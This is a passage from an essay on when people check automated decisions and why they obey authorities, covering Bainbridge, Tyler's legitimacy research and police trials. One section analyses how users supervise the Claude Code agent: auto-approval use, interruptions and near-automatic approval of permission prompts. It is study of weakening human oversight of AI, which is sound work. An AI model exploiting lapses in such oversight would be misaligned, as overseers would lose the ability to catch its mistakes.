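The same rule shows how a sensible decision to check less can go wrong. If the caseworker leaves out the claimant's losses and counts only the £60 that an error costs the office, checking will not seem worthwhile to her until more than a tenth of the calculations are wrong. Checking less can also erode her skill. With an error rate of 1.5 per cent, checking is worthwhile while she catches 80 per cent of errors. If she gets out of practice and catches only 40 per cent, each check saves £3.60, which is less than it costs. She then has reason to check even less.

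She also stops learning what q is. The system may get worse after a change in the benefit rules, and she will not be able to tell if she signs without reading. One solution is to keep checking a random sample. If the office handles 2,000 claims a month and she properly checks 100 of them, she will find a mistake every two or three months while the error rate is 0.5 per cent, and about four a month if it rises to 5 per cent. Checking the sample costs £500 a month and keeps her in practice.

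Random checks use real claims, which gives them an advantage over planting false errors to keep people alert. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. She preferred to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was impractical, to have them practise on a simulator. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training because their operators see so few failures at work, though managers who bought them to save on staff may find this hard to accept.

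### Supervising an AI agent that writes software

Much of this research concerns people watching gauges. More recent evidence comes from Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes software and can run commands on the user's computer. By default, users had to approve each action beforehand, but they could switch to full automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) examined how supervision differed with users' experience.

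People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more while it was working, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users check less often but choose better times to do it. Anthropic's internal results also fit this view. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

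It is also possible that people are paying less attention. The technology news site The Decoder read the same figures as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They still let about 91 per cent of turns run uninterrupted. Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

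Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more human input. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may also have supervised the agent differently from the start.

When other companies' software used Anthropic's models as agents, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. The drop is understandable, since approving every step of a long task is impractical, but it gives some reason for concern because it leaves less supervision where mistakes may be harder to spot. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this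 helps only if it recognises that it is unsure. A user who waits for its questions can miss a problem much as Skitka's students missed the events that their aid did not announce.

To choose between the two readings, we would need to know how many of the agent's serious mistakes users caught, and none of these figures shows that. The reading that scrutiny declined also assumes that approving actions one at a time was effective scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that people who approved an agent's actions individually stopped few of the harmful ones, and fewer as the prompts accumulated.

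According to Anthropic, people approve 97 per cent of these prompts in everyday use. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless checking, because most of the actions are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. It is more telling that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading the plans and forming an opinion.

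On balance, the evidence suggests that experienced users give up a weak form of checking and that at least some of them replace it with a more useful one. It is not yet known how well the replacement works. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells the agent and published the August figures to explain why an automated check would replace most approval prompts.

The result may not apply to the caseworker in any case. Anthropic points out that programmers can run software to see whether it works. Experienced users can let the agent continue if tests will reveal its mistakes later. The caseworker has no equivalent test for a benefit payment, and if she waits for signs of trouble, she may not learn of a mistake until the claimant's landlord writes.

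Automated checking also raises again Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails. Anthropic says its check does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People who follow this advice and leave everything else to the check will review the most dangerous actions with less everyday practice than they used to have.

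## How legitimacy leads people to obey and cooperate

Even when a caseworker checks a decision carefully, the claimant still has to choose how to respond. Suppose the office requires him to report any earnings within seven days. He might comply because he expects the office to catch and fine him if he doesn't. He might comply because he agrees with the rule, since people who earn more need less help. Or he might find the rule fussy and the risk of getting caught tiny, but report his earnings anyway because he thinks the office has the right to make such rules.

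The office receives the same form whatever the claimant's reason for complying, but some of these reasons are more likely to last when circumstances change. If the office dismisses its inspectors, a claimant who complied out of fear can stop complying. If it cuts the deadline to two days, a claimant who agreed with the old rule may not agree with the new one. A claimant who believes the office has the right to decide could keep complying after both changes.

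### Fear, agreement and the right to decide

Fear of punishment works best where officials can watch people. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, point out that smoking bans on planes are easy to enforce because planes have smoke detectors and cabin crew. Phone bans for drivers are harder to enforce because drivers put down their phones when a patrol car comes into view. Tyler and Mentovich also cite research in which threats weakened people's own commitment to the rules, so surveillance created a need for more surveillance.

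Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, accept that people commit fewer crimes when they think the police are likely to catch them. But they report that this deterrent effect is usually small and comes mostly from the certainty of punishment rather than its severity.

People who agree with a law do not need inspectors to make them obey it, but authorities cannot count on that agreement. Most people think murder is wrong whatever the law says. Many do not feel that way about copying software or breaking parking rules, as Tom Tyler notes in *Obeying the Law in America*. People's moral views also conflict on questions such as abortion, so no law could match them all.

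Max Weber identified three sources of legitimacy (tradition, charisma and legality). Legality matters most for a benefits office, where people obey a caseworker because of the post she holds under a set of rules. If she resigns, they no longer have to obey her. By contrast, the authority of a prophet (charisma) or a village elder (tradition) does not depend on being employed. GSDRC's *alternative understandings of legitimacy*, a guide from a research centre on governance, reports that Weber expected all states eventually to rely mainly on legality.

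Weber did not think legitimacy replaced force. *Beyond Procedural Justice* (Bottoms and Tankebe, 2012) recounts his view that people in a modern state regard force as legitimate only if the state permits or prescribes it. An office may eventually send a bailiff to a claimant who refuses to repay, but it will need fewer bailiffs if most claimants think it is entitled to the money.

Weber was explaining why whole systems of rule last. Tyler used a survey to examine a separate question, whether people with more faith in the authorities obey the law more than people with less.

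### Tyler's Chicago study

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in spring 1984. He asked what they thought of the police and courts, how closely they obeyed the law, and what dealings they had had with the authorities in the past year. A year later he interviewed a random 804 of them again, which let him examine whether people whose views had changed had also changed their behaviour.

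Hamilton (1991) reports in the book review *Understanding Legal Compliance* that people's decisions to comply depended mainly on their own moral standards and their sense that the law's demands were legitimate. The likelihood of punishment also mattered, but less than legitimacy did. Legitimacy depended most on whether people thought the authorities followed fair procedures.

Short summaries of the study tend to leave out morality. The book's jacket, for example, contrasts legitimacy only with the fear of punishment. Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because legal authorities can change it more easily than they can change people's morals. This is a good practical reason to study legitimacy, but it doesn't show that legitimacy influences people more than morality does.

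The study relied on what people said about their own behaviour, and some of its most interesting results come from small groups. To examine the effects of personal experience, Tyler used only people who had dealt with the police or courts in a matter where they had something at stake, 652 in the first round and 291 in the second. Hamilton praises the repeated interviews but warns that several causal models might fit the same answers.

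Hamilton also doubts that the findings hold outside stable and fairly prosperous democracies. Revolutionary leaders talk mostly about who gets what, and much less about procedure. A government can delay unrest by letting people complain freely about a potato shortage, but perhaps not once the shortage becomes severe.

### From fair treatment to obedience

Tyler's model begins with four elements of how an authority treats people, including voice, neutrality and respect. Voice is the chance to give one's side before the decision. For example, a claimant has this chance if he can explain, before the office stops his payments, that his employer paid him two months' wages at once. Neutrality means deciding on the facts, by rules that apply to everyone. Officials make their neutrality easier to see by explaining those rules. Respect means courtesy and regard for people's rights.

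The last element, trustworthy motives, is the hardest to demonstrate because people have to infer it. Tyler and colleagues say that officials convey good motives by listening to what people need and, if they cannot provide it, explaining why.

A police officer represents society, so someone insulted by an officer may conclude that society does not see them as a full member. Respectful treatment reassures people that the authorities would take them seriously if they were in trouble. On this view, fair treatment matters even to people who lose their case, because they still learn something about their standing in society.

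People who feel that they belong are more inclined to see the authority as legitimate. The claimant may accept the office's decision immediately, and over time he may start following its rules even when nobody is checking. He may also become more willing to cooperate.

Allen Lind, who has worked with Tyler, explains the effect of fair treatment differently. According to *The Limits of Procedural Justice* (Thacher, 2019), Lind thinks people ultimately care about fair outcomes but often can't judge them, so they take fair treatment as a clue to whether the outcome is fair. A driver rarely knows whether an officer had a good reason to stop her, but if he is polite and explains himself, she assumes he had one.

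The two explanations predict different reactions when people can judge the outcome for themselves. Suppose the claimant receives the full calculation and can see that it is right. If Lind is correct, how politely the office treats him should now matter much less to him. If Tyler is correct, a rude letter should still hurt, because he learns from it what the office thinks of people like him. Both explanations could be partly true.

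### Duty to obey and shared values

Legitimacy includes both a felt duty to obey and a sense that the authority shares one's values, a distinction Jackson (2018) draws in *Norms, Normativity and the Legitimacy of Justice Institutions*. Surveys measure the sense of shared values by asking, for example, whether the police usually act in line with the respondent's own ideas of right and wrong.

A duty to obey regardless of what the instruction is could explain why people comply, but it is harder to see why it would make anyone volunteer help. People report a burglary next door without being ordered to, because they want what the police want or at least trust them to handle it well. Jackson finds that in studies measuring both duty and shared values, shared values tended to be the better predictor of willingness to cooperate. *Popular legitimacy and the exercise of legal authority* (Tyler and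 Jackson, 2014), a national survey in the United States, also supports distinguishing the two.

A single legitimacy score could be the same for two people who respond to an authority differently. For example, two claimants might both know of a gang that files claims under stolen names. The first thinks he must do what the benefits office tells him, but also that it treats poor people as suspects. He repays what it demands and keeps quiet about the gang. The second shares the office's aim of getting money to people who need it. He reports the gang, though he may ignore a form he considers pointless.

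A felt duty to obey is also hard to distinguish from prudence. Bottoms and Tankebe argue that someone who sees the police only as a power over him might still say he ought to obey them, in the sense that one ought to hand one's wallet to an armed robber. In later work, Tankebe therefore leaves duty out of legitimacy and measures whether people think the police are lawful, effective, and fair in both procedures and outcomes. Jackson objects that this assumes people everywhere judge the police by the same four standards, which is one of the things researchers want to test.

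Agreement with the law can look like obedience too. Thacher cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's point that a person who acts lawfully may be doing what he thinks is right, whatever the law requires. Researchers can isolate the effect of legitimacy only by studying rules that people would otherwise want to break.

### Competence and fairness in African countries

Tyler's early evidence came from one American city, but Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) studied the sources of legitimacy across much of Africa in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*. In their model, people become willing to obey a government if they think it is trustworthy and its procedures are fair, and this willingness leads them to comply. A trustworthy government has well-motivated leaders, a competent administration and a record of providing what people need.

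The 2005 Afrobarometer survey included interviews with more than 23,000 people in 18 countries. Respondents said whether they agreed that the tax department "always has the right to make people pay taxes", and answered similar questions about the police and courts. In a model based on these responses, the average respondent had a 74 per cent chance of agreeing for the tax department, 82 per cent for the police and 78 per cent for the courts.

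Administrative competence made the largest difference. People who saw officials as honest and the law as enforced were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept these authorities than people who saw corruption and weak enforcement. People who believed the government treated citizens and their own ethnic group fairly were about 8 points more likely to accept them. Government performance was measured by whether people had gone without food in the past year, and those who never had were about 2 points more likely to accept the authorities. The survey had no measure of leaders' motives.

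The figure for competence combines three questions and the figure for fairness only two, so this result does not show that competence matters twice as much as fairness. For the tax department and the police, competence and fairness had about the same estimated effect per question.

The role of enforcement in the model is also hard to interpret, because people who expect the state to punish tax evaders may simply be afraid. Levi and colleagues think it matters more whether people believe the state will catch others who don't pay. That is plausible, since few people want to be the only one paying honestly, but the survey cannot separate that belief from fear.

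The survey also did not record whether anyone had paid their taxes. Levi and colleagues assumed that trust and fairness come before legitimacy, but people who already accept the tax department could judge it more kindly and give the same answers. The study therefore gives some support to the first half of the model but does not test the second half, in which willingness leads to compliance.

### Legitimacy as more than a belief

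All of this research measures legitimacy by asking people questions. But in *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) argues that legitimacy requires more than rules that can be justified by beliefs shared by rulers and ruled. The authority must also follow those rules, and the people under it must express consent through their actions.

Each condition can fail separately. The benefits office could follow rules that nearly everyone finds justified and still lose expressed consent if many claimants refused to attend its interviews. A researcher following Beetham would have to read the statute and observe what people did, as well as ask them what they believed.

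If expressing consent is part of legitimacy, researchers can't use legitimacy to explain why people express consent. Tyler's narrower definition leaves behaviour out, so researchers can test whether legitimacy causes behaviour.

Bottoms and Tankebe describe legitimacy as a dialogue in which those in power claim the right to rule and their audiences respond. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's distinction between a hostage-taker, who controls people without claiming any right to, and a de facto authority, which claims the right but whose subjects have not accepted the claim. On Bottoms and Tankebe's reading, an authority becomes legitimate when its subjects accept its claim. Their acceptance is always conditional, and they will probably withdraw it if an official they once welcomed turns out to be corrupt.

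Authorities often face several audiences at once. A prison governor needs acceptance from prisoners and the public, who want different things. Taxpayers may approve of checks on benefit claims that claimants regard as harassment. *The anatomy of police legitimacy* adds that the police can't establish their claim to legitimacy alone, because they need others to authorise and endorse it. A benefits office similarly depends on the parliament that gave it its powers.

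Research in prisons also limits one of Tyler's conclusions. Prisoners care a good deal about fair outcomes as well as fair procedures, and Bottoms and Tankebe think this is because news of most incidents spreads through the whole prison. This fits Lind's explanation, since people who can compare outcomes have less need of clues. Claimants who compare the decisions they receive in an online group may be more like prisoners than like drivers at the roadside.

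### When belief outruns the right to rule

Tyler and colleagues acknowledge that people can accept an authority's claim even when the claim is bad. Drawing on Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton, they say that a legitimate authority can lead people to replace their own moral judgement with obligation, and they cite Stanley Milgram's experiments as an example of the harm this can do.

In the early 1960s, Milgram recruited volunteers for what he said was a memory study at Yale University. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The shocks were fake, and the other man was Milgram's accomplice. In the usual version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts, although they faced no penalty for leaving.

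Milgram then moved the experiment to a run-down office building in Bridgeport and used the name of a private research firm with no visible link to Yale. In this setting, 19 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. The drop from the Yale result could easily be chance, so Yale's reputation probably explains little of the obedience. Who gave the orders mattered far more. When an apparent fellow volunteer proposed the shocks, 4 of 20 people continued to the end, and when two experimenters gave conflicting orders, nobody did.

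Milgram thought that people in his laboratory had come to see themselves as instruments of the experimenter and no longer felt responsible. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have since argued that the volunteers continued because they believed in the scientific purpose of the study, and so acted more from shared values than from a duty to obey. A partial replication that Jerry Burger published in 2009 provides some evidence for this. In the final prompt, which was the closest to a plain order, the experimenter told people that they had no other choice, and nobody who received it continued. These people had already resisted three milder prompts, though, so they were the least willing to begin with.

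Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's records and found that volunteers who were convinced the shocks were real were more likely to refuse. Milgram's figure of 65 per cent obedience therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger when asked. But many volunteers who believed the shocks were real still continued, even though the experimenter had no right to ask them to.

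### Thacher's objection and the replies to it

Thacher sees a milder form of the same danger in police reform. Garry McCarthy, who took over the Chicago police in 2011, summed up procedural justice as "It's not what you do, it's how you do it." His department trained thousands of officers to greet people respectfully and explain why they had stopped them, which McCarthy called "selling" the stop. Over his first two years, recorded street stops roughly tripled. An American Civil Liberties Union analysis later suggested that officers had recorded no reasonable suspicion in nearly half of stops.

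If Lind is right, people give a polite officer the benefit of the doubt because they assume he has a lawful reason. A commander who trains officers to be polite while pressing them to make more stops exploits that assumption. Thacher compares this to marketing and argues that a tactic that wins compliance needs moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that it works. Without that scrutiny, nobody can distinguish justified deference from manipulation.

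Thacher finds the same gap in the research. Trainers have considered an officer to be giving people a voice if he takes an honest interest in what they say, "even if it is not going to change anything". Sunshine and Tyler (2003), in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, measured support for the police partly by asking whether officers should be able to search homes for drugs or stolen goods without a judge's permission. A policing style could therefore count as successful on this measure if it persuaded people to give up a protection they ought to keep.

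He would prefer police forces to decide first when to use their powers. In Milwaukee, the police chief also wanted many more traffic stops, but told officers to give warnings instead of tickets where possible. In the late nineteenth century, federal agents enforcing the liquor tax met such hostility that neighbours warned moonshiners when agents were coming. The agents eventually won cooperation by going after only deliberate offenders and granting clemency widely.

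Procedural justice researchers have several answers to this kind of criticism, some of which they gave before Thacher wrote. One is that Tyler set out to explain what makes people accept authority, and he said in *Why People Obey the Law* that judging whether they should was outside the book's scope. That is fair for a work of psychology, but a police department that uses the findings to guide policy can't set the question aside.

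They also argue that procedural justice involves more than good manners. The legal scholar Tracey Meares includes in it careful attention to the facts and a real effort to set aside bias, and an officer who met that standard would make fewer groundless stops. Tyler adds that people in a diverse society will always disagree about what the law should be, so those who lose an argument need some reason to accept the result. Thacher grants this, but thinks governments can often narrow the disagreement by adapting laws to local views or by intervening less.

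Tyler and colleagues say that police will not build lasting legitimacy by treating people fairly during individual stops if the wider practice is unfair. They cite research in which young people the police had repeatedly stopped came to see each new stop as unfair, no matter how the officer behaved. They also found that people's general impression of the police affected legitimacy more than their own encounters did.

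This answer depends on people being able to see the wider practice. A young man whom the police have stopped six times has plenty of experience to judge it by. But a claimant who receives one courteous letter, with a number to call and a clear explanation of the rules, cannot tell how many other people got the same letter by mistake. He also cannot tell from the letter's politeness whether the office's decision was right, so someone else would have to check.

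## What surveys and experiments show about legitimacy and compliance

In Tyler's model, fair treatment leads people to believe that an authority has the right to decide, and this belief leads them to comply. A benefits office that retrains its staff to encourage claimants to report more honestly is relying on both steps, but claimants must first notice that staff are treating them better. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which show whether these attitudes and behaviours are correlated. Far fewer studies have changed how officials behave and measured the effects.

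### How closely fairness, legitimacy and compliance go together

Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, combined 64 studies with 95 samples and about 112,000 people. They calculated average correlations for all the studies, and again for the few longitudinal ones, which followed people over time:

| Correlation between | All studies | Longitudinal studies |
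|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The correlation between legitimacy and compliance is 0.14, about as weak as the average correlation between trust and reliance in Patton's review. Perceived legitimacy accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in compliance, so the office could not identify the honest claimants by asking claimants what they think of it.

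Even a weak correlation between legitimacy and compliance can matter to an office with many claimants. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 claimants fail to report their earnings. If the whole correlation is causal, raising everyone's belief in the office's legitimacy by half a standard deviation would cut that number to about 880. That would be a large shift in belief, since it would move the average claimant to what is now the 69th percentile. But the office can't change beliefs directly. If it made its treatment of claimants seem fairer by half a standard deviation, belief in its legitimacy would rise by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and about 940 claimants would still fail to report.

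The longitudinal studies seem more favourable to the model. When Walters and Bolger used them to estimate each link while holding the others constant, legitimacy still predicted compliance but fairness did not (its coefficient was −0.01, compared with 0.05 across all samples). We would expect this result if fair treatment affects compliance only by making an authority seem legitimate. As Walters and Bolger acknowledge, we would also expect it if legitimacy affects compliance and fair treatment has no effect on compliance at all.

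The higher figure of 0.23 may also reflect who was in the studies more than when researchers questioned them. It comes from seven samples, five of known offenders (such as Dutch prisoners, Australian tax offenders and Canadian teenagers on probation) and two of schoolchildren. Walters and Bolger found a stronger link between legitimacy and compliance in younger samples.

The overall figure of 0.14, by contrast, may well understate the true link for everyday rules. Of the 55 samples behind it, 27 come from a single European survey in 2010, which used two questions to measure compliance, one about exaggerating or falsifying insurance claims and one about buying stolen goods. Within that survey, the correlation ranged from −0.01 in Ukraine to 0.17 in Ireland and Spain. If few people admit to either offence, answers hardly vary, and even a strong influence of legitimacy would be hard to detect.

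The correlation of 0.47 between fairness and legitimacy is probably too high, because many questionnaires use questions about much the same thing to measure both. In one American sample, where the correlation was 0.77, the fairness questions included whether the police act professionally, and the legitimacy questions included whether most officers are honest. Jackson and Gau's warning about counting trust as part of legitimacy applies here.

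### How much a sense of belonging explains

Tyler thinks fair treatment matters largely because people take it as a sign that they belong. Researchers test this by asking about social identity, meaning how strongly people identify with their nation, their community or the police. Across 123 policing studies with 200,966 participants, social identity correlated with legitimacy about as strongly as fairness did (0.39 and 0.41).

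Only 19 samples measured fairness, identity and legitimacy together. In them, the path from fairness to identity was 0.31 and the path from identity to legitimacy was 0.25. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect through identity of 0.08, compared with a direct effect of 0.43. Identity therefore accounts for about 15 per cent of the link between fairness and legitimacy, which supports Tyler's explanation but leaves most of the link unexplained.

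Even that share depends on the assumption that fair treatment strengthens identity. People who already feel they belong may instead judge the police more kindly. The correlation between identity and legitimacy also varies with how researchers measure identity. It was highest, at 0.55, when they asked people how much they identified with the police. That question is similar to asking whether the police share one's values, which many researchers count as part of legitimacy.

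The link between fairness and legitimacy also tends to be stronger in more developed countries. In the two Nigerian samples that Walters and Bolger included, it was only 0.14 and 0.07. Levi and colleagues found that administrative competence made a large difference to legitimacy in African countries, so courtesy may matter less than other concerns to people whose police are often corrupt or absent.

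### The dispute over what causes what

In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that none of these correlations had been shown to be causal. Their essay, Tyler's reply and their response all appeared in volume 13 of the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*.

People's views of an authority's fairness may be a result of their belief in its legitimacy, or of their own compliance, rather than a cause. A claimant who already thinks the office is legitimate may read a curt letter charitably, while one who has been hiding his earnings has a motive to decide that the office is unfair. Walters and Bolger describe some evidence of the first effect, from an earlier study by Walters of young men with long records of delinquency. The men's belief in the legitimacy of the authorities at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but their views on fairness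 at 18 did not predict their belief in legitimacy at 19.

Fairness, legitimacy and compliance may also share causes. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that people's perceptions of the police come from a lifetime of historical, cultural, community and family influences. Similarly, a man whose parents taught him that officials are decent and rules should be followed may report fair treatment, think the tax office legitimate and declare all his income, even if none of these influences the others. Nagin and Telep consider this a more fundamental objection than the shortage of randomised trials, because it gives reason to expect that one or two polite encounters will change very little.

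Surveys also measure how fairly people thought they were treated, but an authority can change only how it actually treats them, and the two may not match. Terpstra (2021) compared observers' ratings of Dutch police officers with the views of the people those officers dealt with in 218 cases, and found no evidence that behaviour the observers rated as fairer made people feel more fairly treated. But if most of the officers were reasonably polite, the differences between them may have been too small for anyone to notice.

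Nagin and Telep are especially doubtful that fair treatment reduces crimes such as robbery, because most people accept the laws against those crimes whatever they think of the police. That doubt applies less to a rule such as the benefits office's seven-day deadline for reporting earnings, which nobody would think to follow if an authority hadn't set it.

Tyler conceded that little research in policing had tested how fair treatment shapes legitimacy and compliance. But he argued that extensive research in social psychology and management made the model plausible enough to act on. That research suggests that training can change how officers behave, and that officers whose managers treat them fairly will treat the public better. Nagin and Telep replied that they and Tyler now mainly disagreed about what to tell policymakers.

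In 2015 a US presidential task force on policing said research had shown that fair treatment leads people to trust officers, and that "the community therefore feels obligated to follow the law". Nagin and Telep seem right that the evidence did not justify that "therefore". Findings from workplaces also may not apply to policing, because employees deal with their managers every day and can resign, while most people rarely meet a police officer and cannot choose another force. Nagin and Telep still want police to treat people fairly, because they think fair treatment is valuable whether or not it reduces crime.

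### Testing whether the causes run backwards

Trinkner and colleagues (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, tested the first of these worries with young people in New Hampshire who had been answering surveys about the police and their own delinquency for several years. 393 of them read about Edward, who asks the police for a permit to play music in a park. The officer always refuses, but in some versions he listens to Edward's reasons first, and in others he cuts Edward off. Some versions also mention that a friend got a permit because the friend's parents knew an officer.

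Participants thought the officer was fairer and more legitimate when he listened and showed no sign of favouritism. Their earlier opinion of the police made no difference to how fair they thought he was, with coefficients between −0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.46 to 0.50 for whether he listened. This is evidence against the idea that people judge an officer to be fair because they already consider the police legitimate.

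However, earlier opinions did affect how legitimate the officer seemed (0.16 to 0.24), even when participants had given them almost three years before. Participants who had reported more delinquency in the surveys 31 months or one month before the experiment also judged him less fair. Trinkner and colleagues found no such link for the survey 17 months before, and there is no obvious reason why it should differ.

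The story left little room for interpretation, because an officer who cuts someone off is not listening. Real encounters are often more ambiguous. A claimant who gets a two-line reply to a long letter could decide that the caseworker was busy or that she didn't care, and which he decides might depend on his existing view of the office. That could be why Walters found signs of reverse causation in young men's general views of the authorities, while Trinkner and colleagues found little sign of it in judgements of a single scene.

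### What police programmes achieved

The most direct way to test the model is to change what the police do. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Legitimacy in Policing*, reviewed 41 evaluations of police programmes that either aimed to increase legitimacy or used at least one element of procedural justice. They reported the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect:

| Outcome | Evaluations | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
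|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and confidence | 29 | 1.75 | 1.54 to 1.99 |
| Compliance and cooperation | 8 | 1.62 | 1.13 to 2.32 |
| Perceived procedural justice | 14 | 1.47 | 1.16 to 1.86 |
| Perceived legitimacy | 7 | 1.58 | 0.85 to 2.95 |

If half of the people in an area would have complied or cooperated anyway, an odds ratio of 1.62 would raise that to about 62 in 100, which is a substantial effect. The estimate for legitimacy is almost as high, but it comes from only seven evaluations, is very imprecise and is not statistically significant. If half of people accepted the authority beforehand, the interval would allow anything from 46 to 75 in 100 afterwards. Walters and Bolger therefore went too far in taking the review to show that such programmes "did nothing to enhance legitimacy beliefs".

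The review doesn't establish whether legitimacy produced the gain in compliance, because few of the evaluations measured both. It also doesn't isolate the effect of fair treatment. The programmes ranged from traffic stops to community policing, and Mazerolle and colleagues point out that hardly any randomised experiments had tested the separate elements. Despite the gain in compliance, studies that used police records or self-reports found no effect on reoffending.

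### A trial in three American cities

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) ran a much stronger test in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*. They chose 120 crime hot spots in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, each a residential street between two intersections. They randomly assigned half of the streets to officers trained in procedural justice and half to officers told only to reduce crime. They also paired the 28 officers by background and randomly chose one from each pair to take a 40-hour course on voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. Telep, one of the model's main critics, helped run the trial, and Tyler was among those who advised on the training, so neither side can easily dismiss the trial as the other's work.

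Observers joined officers on 129 shifts, without knowing which of them had taken the course, and recorded 508 interactions with the public. The trained officers behaved more fairly overall, by 0.39 of a standard deviation, and were disrespectful less often. They gave people more voice and were more neutral and respectful, but their motives did not come across as significantly more trustworthy. They made over 60 per cent fewer arrests than the other officers.

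During the nine months of the trial, recorded crime on the intervention streets was 14 per cent lower than it would have been had it followed the trend on the comparison streets. Residents there became less likely to say that the police harassed people or used too much force. But views of police fairness in general hardly differed between the two groups of streets, and the same was true of belief in police legitimacy, whether residents were asked about their own street or the whole city.

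Officers in the trial by Weisburd and colleagues behaved more fairly, but this seems to have done little to change how fair residents thought the police were. Residents' ratings of police fairness rose by only 0.10 of a standard deviation relative to the comparison streets, which could easily be chance. Even if fairness affects legitimacy as strongly as the surveys suggest, a rise that small would increase legitimacy by only about 0.05 of a standard deviation, and the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.20 or more. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support the model in which fair treatment leads to legitimacy, but the trial is weak evidence on whether people who feel more fairly treated come to see the police as more legitimate.

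The study mostly shows how hard it is to change a neighbourhood's opinion by training a few officers. Other officers still answered emergency calls, and the trained ones provided only about half of the police time on their streets (61 per cent in Houston). Many of the surveyed residents may never have spoken to a trained officer. The pandemic also forced the researchers to do the final Houston survey by telephone, and they reached only 109 people.

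A general rise in legitimacy does not explain the fall in crime. Part of the fall could be due to record-keeping, because an arrest normally produces a crime report and the trained officers made far fewer arrests. Residents' calls to the police about crime, which do not depend on arrests, fell by a relative 9 per cent, but this was not statistically significant. On the other hand, recorded crime fell by more than average in Cambridge, where neither group made many arrests. Fair treatment may also have changed the behaviour of the few people on each street who were likely to offend, and they may not be the people who answer the door to an interviewer.

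Whatever the reason, the police did not first have to convince residents in general that they were legitimate. This is evidence that crime can fall without a rise in public legitimacy, although residents may already have had enough faith in the police for the approach to work. Similarly, if a benefits office's records showed that clearer and more considerate letters led more people to report their earnings on time, the office would have good reason to keep using them even if a survey found no change in how claimants saw its authority.

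### A failed trial in Scotland and what came of it

In the American trial, training changed how officers behaved. The Scottish Community Engagement Trial, which tested procedural justice in roadside stops, did not achieve even that. Drivers who met officers from the experimental group did not feel more fairly treated, and were if anything slightly less satisfied. Because the trial did not increase fair treatment, it can't show what effects fair treatment has.

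Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, found another use for the data. He asked how much of the effect of a stop on a driver's view of police legitimacy passed through the driver's sense of having been treated fairly. The method is called causal mediation analysis. Let Y be the driver's belief in legitimacy and M the perceived fairness of the stop, with 1 standing for the experimental condition and 0 for an ordinary stop. Then:

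Indirect effect = average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

Direct effect = average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Y(1, M(0)) is how legitimate a driver would consider the police after an experimental stop that felt as fair as an ordinary stop would have felt to them. The direct effect and the effect through perceived fairness add up to the total effect of the experimental condition. If the direct effect is zero, the experimental stop changed drivers' views of police legitimacy only by changing how fair the stop seemed.

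Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)), so researchers have to estimate it from other drivers. To do so, they must assume that no unmeasured factor affects both perceived fairness and legitimacy. Random assignment makes the two groups of drivers comparable, but drivers who felt well treated may still differ in other ways from those who didn't. Nagin and Telep's worry about upbringing therefore applies even in a randomised trial. Researchers can calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn the result, but they can't rule one out.

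Pósch found that the stop affected legitimacy through perceived fairness. He also ran several online experiments in the United States and Britain, and concluded that most of the evidence fits the theory. Duty to obey influenced compliance with the law, while a sense of shared values influenced willingness to cooperate. Jackson had drawn much the same distinction from surveys.

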